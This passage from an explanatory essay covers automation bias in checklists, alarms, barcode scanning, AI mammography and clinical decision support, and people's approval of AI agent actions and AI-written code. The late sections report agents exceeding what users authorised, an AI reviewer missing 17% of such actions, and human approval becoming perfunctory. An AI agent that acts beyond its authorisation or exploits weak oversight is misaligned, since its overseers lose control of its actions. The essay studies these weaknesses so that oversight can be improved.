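Direct measurements are scarce. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, cites an unpublished Boeing simulator study in which errors were 46% lower with electronic checklists than with paper. Myers also cites an experiment in which 20 Boeing 747 crew members looked up information and calculated performance figures twice as fast with an electronic source, and gave about 1.3 times as many correct answers. In a randomised trial of simulated emergencies in children, Watkins (2016), in *Mode of Information Delivery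 Does Not Effect Anesthesia Trainee Performance*, found no difference between paper and electronic aids. The electronic aids probably had no sensors, so they would only have displayed the same advice in another form.

### When the list does the looking

NASA researchers suspected early on that pilots would stop looking at the controls if the checklist did it for them. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had 12 airline crews fly a routine four-leg trip in a simulator, using paper or one of two electronic lists. One electronic list sensed the controls but still required a pilot to acknowledge each item, while the other marked items complete automatically. They reported evidence of a possible drawback to the fully automatic version.

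*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) describes how crews handled a failing engine. A later review by Parasuraman and Manzey reports that 75% of crews with an automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with a paper one. If all 12 crews took part, that is presumably three crews out of four against one out of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Mosier and colleagues concluded that crews gather less information when they rely on the checklist for the state of the aircraft, and also when they do the steps from memory.

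Skitka's report for NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, describes larger experiments with students. In one, 80 students kept a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map for events that required them to press a button. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The aid missed six of the 100 events and gave the wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

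| Events | Students with the aid | Students without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 83.0 correct | 71.9 correct |
| 6 that the aid missed | 2.4 missed | 0.2 missed |
| 6 on which the aid was wrong | Followed it 3.9 times | No instruction to follow |
| All 100 | 88.7 correct | 83.7 correct |

The aid improved the students' overall score by about five correct responses in 100, but it made them much worse at the events it missed. That improvement may not be worth it if a missed event can cause a crash.

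Excessive trust in the machine doesn't fully explain the result, because the students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. They thought it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%.

Skitka's next experiment is evidently the one that Bertović describes, in which two-person crews did no better than individuals. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. Both people in each pair were responsible for monitoring, but only the pilot pressed the buttons, and the co-pilot also did multiplication problems. Across both groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce and followed an average of 3.25 of its six wrong instructions.

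Telling people that they must verify the aid's instructions did not help, and neither did displaying the word "verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed from 3.84 to 2.59, but they missed as many events the aid did not announce as before. One plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives a trained person something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when the aid gives no alert.

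Professional pilots make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that making them account for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. Some pilots also remembered seeing signs that confirmed the automation's message, though there had been none.

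### Warnings and interlocks

A configuration warning works even if nobody starts a checklist. On most airliners, a horn or recorded voice sounds if the pilots increase thrust for take-off while the flaps are outside the permitted range. It can alert a crew that forgot to set the flaps, but it generally can't detect a permitted setting that is wrong for that runway and weight.

A warning may also fail to sound, as at Detroit and Madrid, or the crew may not understand it. In 1996 a Continental Airlines DC-9 approached Houston with its hydraulic pumps set too low because the captain had skipped that checklist item. Neither the flaps nor the wheels extended normally. Boorman reports that several alarms sounded, but the pilots were so busy controlling a very fast approach that they did not work out what the alarms meant. They landed with the wheels up, and everyone evacuated safely.

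In 2005 a warning horn sounded in the cockpit of Helios Airways flight 522 because the Boeing 737 was climbing without pressurising its cabin. The same horn served as the take-off configuration warning on the ground, and the crew apparently mistook it for that. They lost consciousness, and all 121 people aboard died.

Researchers can't measure how many accidents these warnings prevent, for the same reasons they can't test flying without checklists. But one of the warnings alerted the crew that rolled onto the runway without completing its taxi checklist.

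An interlock works only if it blocks enough of the action. The Gulfstream jet that crashed at Bedford in 2014 had an interlock meant to stop pilots from advancing the throttles for take-off while the controls were locked. The NTSB found that on other aircraft of the same type, the throttles could move three to four times as far as the designers had intended with the controls locked. Neither the manufacturer nor the US aviation regulator had discovered this during certification.

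Interlocks can also block necessary actions. In a trial published in 2010, Strom and colleagues randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to normal practice or to a near-complete block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin together with an antibiotic that can dangerously strengthen it. Clinicians gave up the order after 57% of the blocks, compared with 13.5% of the alerts under normal practice. But a few patients need even a dangerous combination, and the software could not identify them. Four patients had to wait for drugs they needed, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

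### Barcodes on drugs and patients

In barcode scanning, a nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug's packaging, and a computer compares both with the electronic prescription and gives an alert if they don't match. This is a good check on identity, but it would not have caught the misread weight in the earlier morphine example. The child and the drug were both right, and the code on the packaging doesn't show how much is in the syringe. Scanning also can't reveal that a doctor prescribed the wrong drug.

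Within those limits, the results are better than those for most double checks. In *Effect of bar-code technology on the safety of medication administration* (Poon et al., 2010), observers watched 14,041 doses at a US teaching hospital as it introduced scanning with an electronic drug record. Errors unrelated to timing affected 11.5% of doses on wards without the system and 6.8% on wards with it. Potentially harmful errors fell by about half, from 3.1% to 1.6%.

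Errors in copying out prescriptions fell from 6.1% to zero because the electronic record removed the copying step, not because the scanner caught them. The study was not randomised. *Impact of barcode medication administration on patient safety in UK hospital settings* notes that most of the evidence for scanning comes from the United States.

The benefit also depends on nurses scanning as the designers intended. For *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode-assisted medication administration in hospitals* (2020), van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues had observers follow 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals between 2014 and 2016. The nurses departed from the scanning procedure on 62.7% of 5,793 doses, although they knew someone was watching them. About a third of these departures involved the basic procedure, for example not scanning at all, and more than a quarter involved a problem with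 identifying the patient, such as a missing wristband.

Workload seems to explain this better than carelessness or inexperience. The odds of a workaround were more than five times as high on shifts with at least six patients per nurse, and nearly four times as high in the evening as in the early morning. A nurse's years of experience made no clear difference. Equipment also matters. *Study finds big gaps in barcode safety*, in Today's Hospitalist, reports that Koppel and colleagues found 31 causes of workarounds in five hospitals, including missing barcodes. Nurses there overrode alerts for 10.3% of the medicines they gave.

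Low barcode scanning rates are still a problem. *Efforts Used to Increase Nursing Barcode Scan Rates on a Burn Unit* (Thielges, Rogers and Thibodeau, 2025) reports compliance of 58%, 33% and 50% in the first three months of 2024. The unit's goal was for each nurse to scan at least 95% of the time.

Some hospital pharmacists interviewed for *Facilitators and barriers in using barcode technology* said that scanning saves time by replacing a colleague's check that the drug is correct. That seems sensible, as long as someone still checks the calculation.

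A computer can also do the calculation. While testing an automated form for radiotherapy doses, Nelson, Paxton and colleagues found small errors in old plans that a physicist had already checked by hand (*FMEA occurrence values for four failure modes occurring using look-up tables*, 2020). They repeated 109 calculations from five years of work. About 10% contained a typing error and 6% a number read from the wrong part of a table. Each error changed the final result by less than 1.7%, so the physicists had evidently caught any large ones. The form is better at arithmetic than the person calculating or the person checking, but it would still calculate the wrong dose from a wrong measurement.

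### AI as a second reader

Unlike these devices, an AI system can assess things that have no simple right setting, such as a shadow on an X-ray. The strongest evidence comes from breast screening, where many European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram.

The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to this double reading or to reading supported by AI. According to Lund University, whose researchers led the trial, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious findings for them. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarises early results, in which AI-supported reading reduced reading work by 44% and detected 29% more cancers. That reduction implies that only around one woman in ten in the AI group had a second full reading.

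Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the patient, so finding more is not necessarily better. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with double reading.

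ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* presents this as a 12% reduction, which claims too much. The rates correspond to about 82 cancers in one group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, the true effect could plausibly lie anywhere between a 35% reduction and an 18% increase. The trial's aim was to show that the AI-supported method was not substantially worse than two radiologists, and it did show that.

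The evidence that the method detects more cancers is stronger. Screening detected 80.5% of all the cancers found in the AI group and 73.8% in the other. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women were correctly cleared, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Screening detected about 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Many of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and a few might never have caused harm. The trial has not shown that the method reduces deaths.

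The trial's design may have reduced some problems that affect pairs of people. Software doesn't lose concentration because cancers are rare. The women whose scans went to two radiologists were also at higher risk, so cancers were more common among the scans those radiologists read. But the AI's marks could lead a radiologist to look less carefully elsewhere, as the robot's marks seem to have done in the circuit-board experiment. The trial tested the risk scores and the marks together, so it can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that AI could read mammograms without a radiologist.

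### An AI that questions a clinician

The Nairobi clinic chain Penda Health used an AI to check clinicians' decisions during patient visits. The AI reviewed the clinician's notes at set points and showed a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians had to look at the explanation only when the signal was red. This design limited interruptions and left the decision with the clinician.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared clinicians with and without an AI system across 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics. The researchers were from Penda and OpenAI, whose model the system used. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the AI made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

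As with checklists, installing the system was not enough. At first, clinicians often didn't correct the problems that red signals flagged. After managers introduced coaching and feedback, about 20% of visits in the AI group ended with a red signal, compared with about 40% in the other group, whose clinicians did not see the signals. Some of that difference could come from better notes rather than better care, although the reviewing doctors' ratings suggest that care improved too.

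When staff followed up, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Penda then began working with the health organisation PATH on a trial designed to measure patient outcomes. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result. The 2025 study used GPT-4o, which is now more than two years old, so a current model might catch more errors.

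### When the AI is wrong

In MASAI and at Penda, people still made the final decisions. They can correct the AI's errors only if they notice them, and experiments show that its advice makes them harder to notice.

In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a rating attributed to an AI, but the researchers had chosen these ratings themselves and made 12 of the 40 wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

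| Radiologists' experience | Suggested rating correct | Suggested rating wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped considerably, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. These readings were primed checks, and they failed in much the same way as primed checks between two nurses. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a good screening system's would be, so the radiologists had more reason to distrust them than they would in a clinic, but most still followed them.

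Training people in AI doesn't solve the problem either. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a language model. All had taken a 20-hour course on using such models, including how to evaluate their answers. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. Skitka's students also still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions after learning about automation bias.

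Using AI for a long time may also weaken the skills people need to check it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish doctors who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics could explain part of the decline. If the decline is real, a hospital can't assume that its staff will perform as well as before when the AI fails.

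### Approving what AI agents do

AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as changing files and running commands on a computer. Many ask a person for permission before certain actions. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests.

That figure shows that the task has the features that make human checkers unreliable. The answer is nearly always yes, each request interrupts other work, and the user has just read the agent's own account of what it intends to do. A user who approves a harmful action will often see no immediate sign that it was harmful. The figure doesn't show that users were careless, because most of the requests may have been harmless.

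Many experienced users stop checking each step. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without asking in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with long experience. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving actions to supervising them. That may be a better use of attention, but it works only if they are watching when something goes wrong and can still undo it.

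Anthropic has since offered a mode in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. The reviewing model missed 17% of a set of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded what the user authorised. The set is small, and nobody reported how many of the same actions users would have caught. Fatigue doesn't affect a model's hundredth review, but two models trained in similar ways may misjudge the same action. Engineers would have to measure how often the two models make the same mistakes before multiplying their miss rates to estimate how often both would fail.

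### Reviewing code faster than people can read it

Software companies have long required one programmer to review another's changes before adding them to a product. With AI, the number of changes has grown much faster than the number of reviewers. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering work, analysed data from more than 10,000 developers. Those on teams that used AI heavily completed 98% more code changes, and the time spent on reviews rose by 91%.

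Human review still finds problems that automated tests miss. In a study published in March 2026, the AI evaluation group METR asked people who maintain open-source software to review changes written by AI systems. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that had passed automated tests. The systems dated from 2024 and 2025, so the share may be lower for current ones. The reviewers also knew their projects well and had agreed to examine the changes carefully.

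Everyday review is often less careful. Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, surveyed more than 1,100 developers for a report published in January 2026. Of these, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Distrust was evidently not enough to make them check, as Skitka had found among students who underrated their aid. The true share who always check may be lower than 48%, since surveys tend to overstate how careful people are.

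A moderately good review protects much less as the number of changes grows. Suppose one change in 20 contains a serious error and a reviewer catches nine out of ten of those. At 20 changes a week, one serious error gets through every ten weeks. At 200 changes a week, one gets through every week, even if the reviewer still catches nine out of ten with a tenth of the time for each change. AI-written code would have to contain far fewer serious errors per change to keep the number that get through the same.

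AI output also lacks some familiar warning signs. A nurse who is unsure about a dose may hesitate, and a colleague can ask why. AI-written text and code usually look just as polished when they are wrong, so the reviewer gets less help in deciding where to look. A flaw in a widely used model can also produce the same error in thousands of organisations at once, whereas one nurse's misunderstanding affects the patients on one ward.

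Some companies have responded by changing who must approve work. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that after a series of outages, Amazon had told junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI. Amazon disputed parts of the report and said only one of the incidents involved an AI tool.

Experienced checkers may well catch more, as they did in the simulation of double-checking medicines. But a rule like this sends a growing number of changes to a smaller group, who then have less time for each. It would probably work better if it applied only to changes that could do serious damage or would be hard to reverse, and if the senior engineer examined each change before reading the AI's explanation.
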